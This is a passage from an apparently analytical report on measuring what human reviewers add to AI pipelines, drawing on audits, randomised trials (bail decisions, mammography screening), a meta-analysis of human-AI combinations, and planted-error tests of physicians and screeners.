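The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which someone judges a sample of both blocked and delivered outputs. Suppose a filter blocks 500 of 10,000 outputs, and experts examine 200 from each group. They find that 120 of the blocked outputs and 4 of the delivered ones are bad. Scaling up, about 300 of the 500 blocked outputs were bad, as were about 190 of the 9,500 delivered ones. The filter's catch rate is

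300 / (300 + 190) ≈ 61%

An analyst who forgot to scale up would see that 120 of the 124 bad outputs in the audit had been blocked, and report a catch rate of 97%.

The 61% estimate is still rough, mainly because it depends on only 4 bad outputs found among the delivered ones. The true share of bad delivered outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the catch rate between roughly 39% and 85%. Since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the delivered outputs, the company should spend most of its auditing budget on them.

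The sample also has to be random. At UC Davis, volunteers rated drafts from their own appointments, and most rated fewer than the 20 requested. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. Even a random audit provides only an expert's opinion of what would have happened, and it may miss harms that appear only when someone uses the output.

A *holdout* can reveal those harms. The company lets a random share of outputs skip the stage and observes what happens. If the filter flags 500 outputs a month and the company delivers a random 5% of them anyway, it will have real outcomes for about 300 flagged outputs after a year. If 60% of those are bad, the company will have delivered 180 bad outputs that the filter would have stopped. That may be acceptable for unwanted advertising, but not for dangerous medical advice, where an audit would be better.

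A small holdout, in which only a few outputs in a thousand skip the filter, measures the filter's effect while everyone's behaviour stays the same, because the reviewers who work after the filter probably won't notice. It can't show how they would adapt if the filter were removed.

Accidental outages can sometimes show what a filter adds. ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes edits it judges to be vandalism on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared these periods with periods when the bot was running. Without the bot, the time it took to undo an edit almost doubled, but volunteers and other tools took over much of its work and eventually undid the bad edits it would normally have caught.

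The bot's leave-one-out contribution was therefore small when measured by how much vandalism Wikipedia eventually removes, but large when measured by how long readers are exposed to it. On a page with steady traffic, an insult that stays up twice as long reaches twice as many readers. Counting the bot's reverts would have given it full credit for work that others would have done later, while ignoring its speed.

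The outage dates were not randomly assigned, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results. The outages were also short, and volunteers may work harder for a week or two during an emergency than they could for a year. If so, the bot's long-run contribution would be larger than these periods suggest.

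## Randomised comparisons of people, models and the two together

In a randomised trial, unlike in ClueBot NG's accidental outages, chance decides which cases or people get which version of the pipeline. With enough cases or people, the groups will be much the same in every other respect.

A full comparison of a person and a model has three groups, or *arms*. In the first, a person works alone. In the second, the model's output is used without review. In the third, the person works with the model's output. If H, M and HM are the average quality in these arms, then HM − M is what the person adds to the model, and HM − H is what the model adds to the person. A stricter test is whether HM is higher than both H and M. Many trials lack one of the arms, so they cannot measure both differences.

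| Missing arm | What the trial can still show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Whether the model helps the person | Whether the person improves on the model |
| Person alone | Whether review improves the model's output | Whether the person would do better without the model |
| Person with model | Which of the two is better alone | How well they work together |

Suppose people get 60% of answers right alone and 75% with a model's help, a gain of 15 points. If the model alone would have got 65%, their review adds 10 points, but if it would have got 80%, their review makes the results 5 points worse. A trial can't distinguish these cases unless it also tests the model alone. Trials often omit this test because the law, ethics or safety rules out letting a model act alone.

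### A judge with and without a risk score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had this limitation. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula based on age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

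In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. Chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the judge always made the final decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) give these counts in a preprint of the paper:

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
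| Both chose bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| Formula chose bail, judge chose bond | 195 | 162 |
| Formula chose bond, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 76%. But the judge granted 705 bonds in each group, so the recommendation seems to have affected who got a bond more than how many people did. These figures don't show whether the decisions improved, because an evaluator would need to know which ones were mistakes.

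The judge can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to grant a bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, which the court will find out about. The second is to set bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a bond. Nobody can observe the second mistake, for the same reason that a company can't learn from its delivery records whether a blocked output was good.

The two groups can still be compared because people were assigned to them at random. Each group should therefore contain the same share of harmless people, meaning those who would stay out of trouble on a bond. Every harmless person gets either a bond or bail, so if the judge grants bonds to a larger share of them in one group, the judge must be setting bail for a smaller share there.

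Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge grants 750 bonds, and 170 of those people are arrested again. With it, the judge grants 740, and 150 are arrested again. The first kind of mistake falls by 20. The number of harmless people with a bond rises from 580 to 590, so the second kind falls by 10. In total there are 30 fewer mistakes, or

(0.150 − 0.170) − (0.590 − 0.580) = −0.030

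The calculation gives the change in the error rate but not the rate itself. There could be 50 harmless people with bail in the first group and 40 in the second, or 150 and 140.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in their total. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the team presents them as an illustration of the method.

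The method assumes that the recommendation affects people's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told someone about their high score and the warning changed what they did. The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. The same judge worked with and without recommendations and might have learned from the formula which facts to weigh, which would make decisions in the two groups of cases more alike. The team limited the analysis to first arrests partly to make this second assumption more credible, and an earlier study of the trial found evidence consistent with it.

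Another limitation is how the method defines a mistake. If someone would commit a new crime with or without bail, the method counts bail as the correct decision even though it does not prevent the crime.

### Why the formula alone gives only a range

No group in the trial had the formula decide alone, but its recommendation is known for every case. When the formula and the judge agreed, replacing the judge with the formula changes nothing. When the formula chose bail and the judge chose a bond, the outcome on a bond is known. The difficult cases are the 89 in the first group where the judge set bail and the formula would have granted a bond, because nobody knows what these people would have done on a bond.

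Suppose that 50 of the 195 people who got a bond against the formula's advice were arrested again. Following the formula would have avoided those 50 mistakes but set bail for 145 harmless people. The rest depends on the 89:

| Change in mistakes if the formula decided alone (943 cases) | If all 89 were harmless | If none of the 89 were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Bail for harmless people | +56 | +145 |
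| Bonds followed by a new arrest | −50 | +39 |
| All mistakes | +6 | +184 |

The formula would certainly set bail for more harmless people, but it might either raise or lower the number of bonds followed by an arrest. The total can vary by 178 mistakes, or about 19 percentage points (2 × 89/943), because each of the 89 people counts either for or against the formula.

The second group narrows the range because the judge set bail in only 70 such cases there. Assignment to the groups was random, so outcomes observed in one can be used to estimate those missing from the other. The range can therefore be no wider than 2 × 70/948, or about 15 points, before allowing for sampling error. If the judge had always granted a bond when the formula recommended one, the range would shrink to a single value.

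The actual results show the same pattern as this example. The formula alone would set bail for substantially more harmless people than the judge does, counting as harmless anyone who would not be arrested again if released. The difference in bonds followed by an arrest was generally not significant. The formula's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white people, but the result for everyone together was unclear.

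The choice also depends on how bad each mistake is. If ℓ is the harm of unnecessary bail relative to that of a bond followed by an arrest, then

total harm = share of bonds followed by an arrest + ℓ × share of unnecessary bail

The evidence favours the judge over the formula when ℓ is at least 1.78. It is inconclusive at lower values, and it does not favour the formula at any value from 0.01 to 100. For violent crime, the 2024 preprint puts the threshold at only 0.35, probably because violent arrests were so rare (5% of cases) that nearly all the extra bail would have been unnecessary.

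So the judge seems to improve on the formula by setting less unnecessary bail, but the formula does not detectably improve the judge's decisions. A trial that compared only the judge with and without the formula would not have shown the first result. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the recommendation might help. The best rule they found was to show it to the judge only when all three risks were high, which lowered the error rate by just 1 point.

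The same method can test a model that wasn't used in the trial, if researchers can get its decision for each old case. The team gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same inputs as the formula and asked it to choose bond or bail. Llama 3 would also have set bail for substantially more harmless people than the judge did, in every subgroup the team examined. The judge may have known things about a case that these inputs left out, so a newer model with the full case file might do better. Researchers could test one on the same cases without a new trial, though the range would widen each time the model granted a bond to someone for whom the judge had set bail.

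### The same experiments with three baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 that qualified. Some experiments tested several conditions or measures, so there were 370 results.

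To compare such different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated g for the person and model together against each possible baseline:

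| | Results | Against the better of the two alone | Against the person alone | Against the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 (not significant) |
| Model better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) | +0.52 | +1.07 |

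The +0.64 and the −0.23 describe the same people doing the same tasks. The first means that a person usually did better with the model's help than without it. The second means that one of the two alone, usually the model, would have done better than both together. Someone could therefore argue for or against combining people and AI by choosing which number to quote.

The last column, rather than either of these numbers, shows the contribution of human review as this report defines it. The average contribution is positive but could be due to chance. It also combines opposite effects, because adding a person made the results worse when the model was the better of the two and much better when the person was.

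The "better of the two alone" is a sensible standard for an organisation that can choose any of the three arms. It is less relevant to a hospital where a clinician must approve every reply. That hospital can choose only whether the clinician uses the model, so the +0.64 is closer to what it needs.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that bears on why a person might make a better model's results worse. Cabrera, Perer and Hong showed people a program's answer before asking for their own. The program was right 73% of the time on both tasks below.

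| Task | Person alone | Program alone | Person with program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people using the program were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the program alone. With the birds, the two together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the program.

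A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the person's and the program's mistakes are independent and that the final answer is always one of their two answers. Then

combined accuracy = P(both right) + P(only one right) × share of those cases settled correctly

For the hotel reviews, the person and the model are both right 40% of the time, and only one is right 48% of the time. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one was right. Always trusting the model would have given 69% in those cases. For the birds, people chose the right answer in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. The figures would change if the mistakes were correlated, but they show that a reviewer can help a model only if she knows when to overrule it.

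Explaining the program's answers to people did not seem to improve their combined performance. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.25 when people saw an explanation and −0.21 when they didn't. Showing people the program's confidence also made no significant difference.

An organisation could instead decide in advance which tasks go to people and which to a model. Only three of the experiments tested this. In one, a model classified the images on which, by its own estimate, it would do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for a model alone. The average result for such designs was positive, but there were too few to rule out chance.

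### Reviewing generated text

Most of these experiments involved choosing from fixed options or giving a number. Only 34 of the 370 results came from what Vaccaro and colleagues call creation tasks, in which people produced open-ended content. These tasks are closer to the pipelines discussed in this report. On these tasks, the person and model together did somewhat better than either alone. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is unlikely to be.

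Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks combine parts that need human knowledge with routine parts that a model can fill in. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two groups of studies probably differed in other ways.

In one experiment, people edited a model's summaries of posts, which is human review in the strict sense. Out of 7, the model's summaries scored 4.7, the edited ones 5.5, and those that people wrote alone 5.8. Review therefore added 0.8 points to the model's drafts, but starting from a draft lowered the writers' scores by 0.3 points. The editors may have accepted wording they would not have written themselves. The value of the drafts would also depend on how much time they saved.

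Such comparisons were rare up to mid-2023. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the relatively few studies measuring how well people perform with generative AI tended not to test the model alone. Without that test, a study can show that writers produce better text with a chatbot, but not that they improve on the chatbot's own text.

A model-alone arm is usually easy to include. When people edit a model's drafts or repair its code, the study can use the model's saved originals as this arm, as long as the graders don't know which versions a person has edited. The bail trial could not do this because the right decision depended on what defendants would have done if released.

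### Objections to the meta-analysis

The most obvious problem is that the experiments appeared before July 2023, and many used much simpler programs than today's language models. In 65 of the 370 results, the researchers simulated the model instead of using a working one. The averages therefore can't be applied directly to the models of 2025 and 2026.

The results changed over time. The average effect of combining people and models, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.56 in papers from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign that experiments have become better designed, but the tasks may also have changed.

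Better models could raise or lower the figure. If a model performs better than its reviewers, the split in the table suggests that the reviewers will more often make its output worse. But a reviewer may still help if she has information the model lacks, such as what a patient said by phone that morning. Experimenters usually give both the same information, which removes one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

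The stricter baseline is also slightly biased against the combination when samples are small. Suppose a person and a model each have a true accuracy of 75%, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 76.7%, because choosing the higher one favours upward errors. A combination with a true accuracy of 75% would then seem, on average, about 1.7 points worse than the better of the two. The bias shrinks as samples grow or if one of the two is clearly better.

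An organisation also can't tell whether people or the model do better until it has measured both. Before the experiment with hotel reviews and birds, few people could have guessed that a program with the same accuracy on both tasks would do better than humans on one and worse on the other.

The true gain from giving a person AI is probably smaller than +0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which a person does better with AI than without it, and they didn't adjust the averages for this. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone.

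Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy, but some organisations keep a reviewer mainly to prevent a few very harmful errors. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 5 are serious, while a person using the model makes 60, of which 1 is serious. The person lowers accuracy, but if a serious error does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 145 ordinary errors to 79. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend measures that weight errors by the harm they do.

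The results vary widely. When a person and model together are compared with the better of the two alone, nearly 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments, not sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular pipeline, whose reviewer might do far better or far worse.

### Replacing a second reader in breast screening

Most of these experiments took place outside ordinary work, but the MASAI trial changed how X-rays were read in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

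In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most examinations therefore had one fewer human reader, but the remaining reader had the program's help.

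The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
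| Cancers found at screening (calculated from the first two rows) | about 262 | about 338 |

The last row uses the formula

cancers found = interval cancers × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)

It agrees with the 29% increase in detected cancers reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The ASCO Post attributes both percentages to earlier analyses of the trial. If there were normally two readings per woman before, a 44% reduction leaves about 1.12 readings per woman.

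The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, a *non-inferiority* test. They decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method narrowly passed. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, which the university's announcement described as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

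The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found about 76 more cancers at screening, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance should have put similar numbers of cancers in both groups, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years under standard reading. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 338 cancers at screening would have raised sensitivity to

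338 / (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4%

More than two thirds of the increase comes from detecting more cancers, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a woman's life or lead to treatment she never needed, and two years is too short to tell which. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, because invasive cancers can spread.

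For a health service, the result is still a good argument for the new arrangement. It needed far less of the radiologists' time, found more cancers and caused no measurable increase in false alarms. The time saved matters because breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes.

The trial can't separate the effect of adding the program from the effect of removing the second reader. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the program's marks helped find a larger number. Keeping two readers for every image and adding the marks might have found even more. A trial with four arms, with one or two readers and with or without the program, would have separated these effects and measured the interaction between them.

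The trial also had no arm in which the program decided alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologist adds. But this problem is easier to address than in the bail trial, because women whom the radiologists recall have further tests and the others have two years of follow-up, which gives some evidence about almost everyone. A researcher could run the program on the stored images from the standard group, set a score above which it would recall a woman, and compare those recalls with the cancers doctors later found. This would still understate how well the program did if it spotted slow cancers that nobody had diagnosed yet.

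### What randomisation leaves open

Randomisation shows whether the change in the pipeline caused the difference in results, within the limits of chance and for the people and cases in the trial. Researchers still have to choose who or what to randomise, and that choice can affect the answer.

When a trial assigns cases at random, as in Dane County, each reviewer works in both arms, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But reviewers may carry habits from one arm to the other. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the gain over a person working alone was larger when the same people worked with and without AI (0.74) than when different people worked in each condition (0.52), but the reason is unknown.

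If chance assigns reviewers instead, habits can't carry over, but the trial needs many more of them. When each person reviews m items, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If 20 reviewers each review 50 items and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 1,000 reviews carry about as much information as 290 reviews by different people.

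Reviewers may also take more care during a trial because they know that someone will score their decisions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and reviewers raise this to 82% in a trial but only to 76% on an ordinary day. Their measured contribution would be 12 percentage points, twice the 6 points they normally add.

People may try harder when they know they are in a trial. If they do, comparing a person and model together with the model alone overstates the benefit of human review, because the model-alone arm contains nobody who could try harder. Randomisation can't remove this bias, because only one of the arms contains people being observed. The comparison with a person working alone is less affected, since both arms contain people who know they are in a trial. If being observed adds 6 points to each arm, the difference between them stays the same.

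A company can reduce the bias by running the trial during normal work for several months and scoring a random sample of outputs afterwards. Reviewers may still have to know about the trial, but they will probably find it hard to stay unusually careful for that long. But a reviewer who was careful in the first month may have grown used to a reliable model by the sixth, so the company should report her contribution for each month as well as the average.

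## Tests that plant known errors for reviewers to find

A *planted-error test* is a cheaper way to study reviewers and needs no comparison group. An evaluator mixes outputs with known faults in among ordinary ones. The share of the planted outputs that a reviewer corrects is her catch rate.

A reviewer's catch rate can't be calculated from a review log, because the log doesn't include the errors she missed. Suppose a reviewer corrected 30 errors in last month's 1,000 drafts. The company then adds 40 drafts with one known error each, and she corrects 24 of those errors. Her catch rate is 60%, give or take about 15 points. If real errors are as hard to notice as the planted ones, the 30 she corrected were about 60% of the total, so the drafts contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50 errors, and about 20 of them reached customers.

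A random audit can also estimate how many errors got through, but it may find only a few. A planted-error test can include as many errors as the evaluator wants. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose them. Invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, and errors copied from old drafts are ones somebody already noticed, so the hardest to spot will be missing. The test also needs drafts without errors, since a reviewer who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

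### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians this way in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

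The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's summary of the paper, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five flagged the problem in the ketoacidosis reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

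Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Those edits would have counted as active review if review were measured by edit rate.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. All but one physician had sent at least one reply with an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But a hospital that relied on such a survey would not have known how many errors its physicians were letting through.

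The test used only four errors, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of mistake. Physicians may also take less care when no real patient is involved, or more care when researchers are watching. A physician answering without a draft might also have overlooked the ketoacidosis, so a low catch rate doesn't show that the draft caused the misses.

### What physicians leave out of their own notes

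To measure the draft's effect, an evaluator also needs the physicians' unaided work. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, the physicians edited a model's drafts for the same cases in a different order. The team planted no errors but found seven of the model's own when it audited the 50 drafts.

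One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. This 83% catch rate is far higher than the rate in the test by Biro and colleagues, but it comes from six people and a single error. Even for that one error, the 95% interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians had also written up the same patient by hand earlier, which probably made the error easier to spot.

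The other six errors were omissions. Of the 36 handwritten notes for those six cases, 21 (58%) lacked the same item. Blaming the model for all six omissions therefore compares it with a perfect note instead of the physicians' own notes. Each physician left out 3.5 of the six items on average, so relying on the drafts would have added at most 2.5 omissions in 50 notes.

Even this comparison is biased against the model, because it covers only items that the drafts lacked, not items that the physicians left out and the model included. Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the raw drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the handwritten notes 4.03.

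Song and colleagues take the 58% as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety. That may be true, but people also overlook important things, as the ketoacidosis reply showed. Someone would have to judge the six items directly to find out. The team also didn't report how often physicians restored a missing item when editing the draft, so the catch rate for omissions is unknown. It could well be lower than for inventions, since a reader has to think of a missing item without any prompt from the draft.

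### From a catch rate to a contribution

A catch rate becomes a contribution only when combined with the number of errors that reach the reviewer. If each faulty output contains one error, then

errors removed per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × real error rate × catch rate − errors the reviewer introduces

The baseline is the same outputs without review. The table uses a catch rate of one third and assumes that the reviewer introduces 5 errors per 1,000 outputs. The first column uses the proportion of faulty drafts in the physicians' test, 4 of 18, and the second uses 2%.

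| Per 1,000 drafts | 22% faulty | 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 222 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 74 | 6.7 |
| Errors introduced | 5 | 5 |
| Net errors removed | 69 | 1.7 |
| Errors after review | 153 | 18.3 |

With the same catch rate, the reviewer contributes about 40 times as much in the first column. Her net contribution is zero when 1.5% of drafts are faulty, because she corrects 5 errors and introduces 5 new ones.

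Biro and colleagues chose the 22% when they designed the test, so it does not estimate how often the model errs. To use the formula, a hospital has to get the real error rate from somewhere else, such as an audit of its raw drafts. If a filter runs before the reviewer, the hospital should use the error rate that remains after filtering.

The errors that reviewers introduce also need counting, and the sound drafts in a planted-error test are a good place to look for them. The Seoul ratings suggest that editing can do harm. The average correctness score fell from 4.45 for the raw drafts to 4.38 after the physicians edited them, although most of the physicians had removed the invented splint. This evidence is weak because the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the difference was no longer significant in a smaller analysis that used only the first rating of each case. Editing also raised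 the conciseness score from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians may have cut details that the raters wanted to keep.

The formula also counts every error equally, so 1.7 greatly understates her value if she corrects wrong doses and introduces only typing mistakes.

### When faults are rare

The second column of the table is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches a third of the errors whether 22% or 2% of drafts are faulty. Research on visual search suggests that she may catch a smaller share when errors are rarer.

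In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Later experiments found the same *low-prevalence effect* in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. Training doesn't remove it, since radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

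In the 2005 experiment, the catch rate fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. If the reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 33% to 25%, she would correct 5 of the 20 errors in the second column. Since she also introduces 5 errors, her net contribution would be zero.

That may be too pessimistic. A review of research on X-ray screening, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explains that when targets are rare, people decide faster that none is present and become less willing to report one, so they miss more threats but raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer who behaved like this would change less of the sound text and so introduce fewer errors. These experiments also used images, and checking a reply for a clinical mistake requires more reasoning than finding a knife in a picture of a suitcase. The size of the effect on people who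 review text is uncertain, though Biro and colleagues thought it might have lowered the physicians' vigilance in their test, where most drafts were sound.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by planting errors as rarely as they occur in real work, but reviewers would then have to read many more drafts. To include 40 faulty drafts, a test would need 2,000 drafts in total at an error rate of 2%, but only about 180 at 22%. Partly for this reason, tests use far more errors than reviewers normally meet, so their catch rates probably overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work.

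### When the model is better

A better model makes fewer errors, but it may also give its reviewers a reason to stop checking. Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models a reviewer who checks only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer but is worth the effort only if the AI's chance of error exceeds 10%. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, reviewers check every item and all the final answers are right. If the AI improves and is wrong 8% of the time, they check nothing and only 92% of the final answers are right.

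To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's mathematics score. He randomly assigned recruiters to get either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and the instructions stated the figure. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table gives results for the other 32, leaving out recruiters who had the almost perfect AI and 19 who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are the average without AI plus the estimated effects.

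| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Recruiter's contribution, compared with the AI alone | | about 0 points | about −11 points |
| Decisions that followed the AI's advice | | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the better one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, their advantage was 0.21 points, close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 10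 seconds longer. They may have been comparing their own judgement with advice they had reason to doubt. It therefore seems more likely that the warning slowed these recruiters down than that the better AI made the others less attentive.

The contribution figures follow Collins's point in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the company would have done best by using the 85% AI without recruiters. People with that AI departed from its advice in about 26% of cases, though it was wrong in only 15%. Their main fault was therefore overruling good advice, as in the hotel-review experiment, and more attention alone might not have fixed it. Collins also points out that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different percentages. They said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some".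 Nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the numbers or the words, and Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

The experiment is still a good reason to repeat a planted-error test after each upgrade, because it shows that reviewers change how they work when they believe the model has changed, contrary to the earlier assumption of fixed behaviour. But lower vigilance can cancel only part of a large improvement. Suppose 60 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the reviewer catches half, so that 30 get through. If a new model produces only 20 faulty drafts, fewer will get through even if she stops reading. But if it produces 40 and her catch rate falls to 20%, 32 will get through, slightly more than before the upgrade.

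### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

If reviewers miss errors because they rarely see any, planting errors regularly might itself raise the catch rate. Airports already use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells a screener who spots it that it was a test. A screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging.

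This is encouraging, but airports that adopt such a system may differ from the others in their training or staffing. Outsiders can't easily check, because performance data on the system are classified. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea in the laboratory by having students search for a rare letter among similar ones. In the first of four experiments, 102 students each completed two blocks of trials. One block had 250 trials, 10% of which contained the target, and the other had 50 extra trials that gave feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials all contained a target and appeared at random points in the block. The students found more of the real targets in the blocks with extra trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

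The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, for example, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore train its clinicians to look for wrong doses, and their rising score would not measure whether they notice a patient who needs urgent care. Becker and colleagues think planting varied threats might help people find weapons in general, but they haven't tested this.

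Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Two readers are a strong baseline, so inserting test images might still help a clinic that can afford only one.

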